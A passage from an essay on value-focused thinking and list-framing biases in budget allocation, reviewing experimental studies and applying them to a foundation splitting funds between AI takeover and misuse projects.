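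Keeney's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, uses air pollution standards as an example. People who draft them usually think in parts per million of each pollutant. If they asked the public what it valued, they would hear about health, visibility and jobs. Someone who starts from health might think of warning people with asthma on days when pollution is high, which would never appear on a list of concentration limits.

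An open call for proposals starts from the available alternatives, whereas Coefficient Giving's search for gaps starts from objectives. But framing a decision in terms of outcomes doesn't guarantee value-focused thinking. A foundation can be certain that AI takeover would be the worst possible outcome and still lack a list of what would need to go right to prevent it, which is where ideas for new projects come from.

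### Does it produce better options?

In León's *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking* (1999), some people listed their objectives before suggesting solutions, and others did the reverse. Selart and Johansen report in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management* that those who began with objectives came up with more solutions and more varied ones. León's study was small, with 14 assessments in each group.

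Selart and Johansen ran their own test with 65 human resources employees of a large Swedish organization. The employees had 40 minutes to suggest ways to save 20,000 kronor, and about half of them also received a set of objectives. Those with objectives produced fewer ideas, about 12 each compared with 17, but their ideas scored higher for innovativeness, 4.38 out of 5 compared with 3.42.

It isn't clear that the more innovative ideas were better. Employees without objectives suggested things like charging more fees and cutting staff benefits, while those with objectives suggested "increase planning" and "focus on creativity and enthusiasm", which might not save any money. Nobody estimated the savings. The researchers also supplied the objectives, whereas Keeney wants people to work out their own. The experiment used only one task, which some employees may have found dull.

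*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports the most favorable results, from five studies of important personal decisions. In the first, people identified fewer than half of the options open to them, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. If people are as likely to miss the best option as any other, they will miss it more than half the time. The other four studies found that using objectives as prompts increased both the number and the quality of options. Keeney invented the method, so an independent replication would be valuable, preferably with organizations, because a foundation trying to prevent AI takeover may know much less about what it wants than a person choosing a career does.

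Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that people are also poor at listing their objectives. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010) reports three later experiments in which the same team tested several kinds of help. Giving people the names of categories increased the number of objectives they listed without lowering the quality. Warning people that they had missed something important and challenging them to do better had the same effect. Sample objectives helped less. A foundation could easily try the second method by telling its staff that their list of dangers is missing several important entries and asking them to try again.

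### Making a budget depend less on the list

One remedy is to regroup the list and allocate again. The foundation with $30 million could divide the money by danger, put the result away, and divide it by project a week later. Takeover would get $12.5 million the first time and $17.5 million the second, so the staff would know that $5 million depended on the headings. Xing and colleagues' second experiment suggests that just showing people both lists doesn't help, but its participants filled in only one list each, so they never had to reconcile their own conflicting answers. Averaging the two budgets would give takeover $15 million. This matches what the staff believe only because a third and two-thirds happen to average to a half, so with other lists the average could be wrong too.

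A funder could also start from unequal defaults. If people adjust too little from equal shares, they should end up closer to the right budget when they start closer to it. A sensible default would be each area's share of scale × tractability, adjusted for what other funders already spend. Last year's budget is easier to find, but it carries over the effects of how last year's options were listed. None of these experiments tested unequal defaults, and people would presumably adjust too little from a bad default too.

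Some direct evidence supports scoring the options first. When Fox and colleagues had MBA students rate snacks before choosing three, the grouping of the snacks influenced their choices less. Li's replications did not include this study. Reviewers could likewise estimate each project's benefit before they see the headings or the size of the budget.

Comparing marginal projects across categories addresses the cause more directly. Suppose the six projects are equally good and the foundation has given each danger $10 million. Each takeover project then has $2.5 million and the misuse project has $10 million, so under logarithmic returns the next dollar does four times as much good at a takeover project as at the misuse project. Moving money until the next dollar does equal good at every project gives each one $5 million, whichever list the staff started from. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's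 software already works this way, so its recommenders don't have to decide what share to give each category.

The method still depends on recommenders' estimates, which a list can also distort. If one research group applies as two teams, a recommender might draw two curves that each start as high as a single curve for the whole group would have, and the software would allocate the group more money for the same work. Recommenders can check for this by asking what the two teams would achieve together.

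Headings remain useful for finding projects, because a heading with nothing under it may prompt someone to look.
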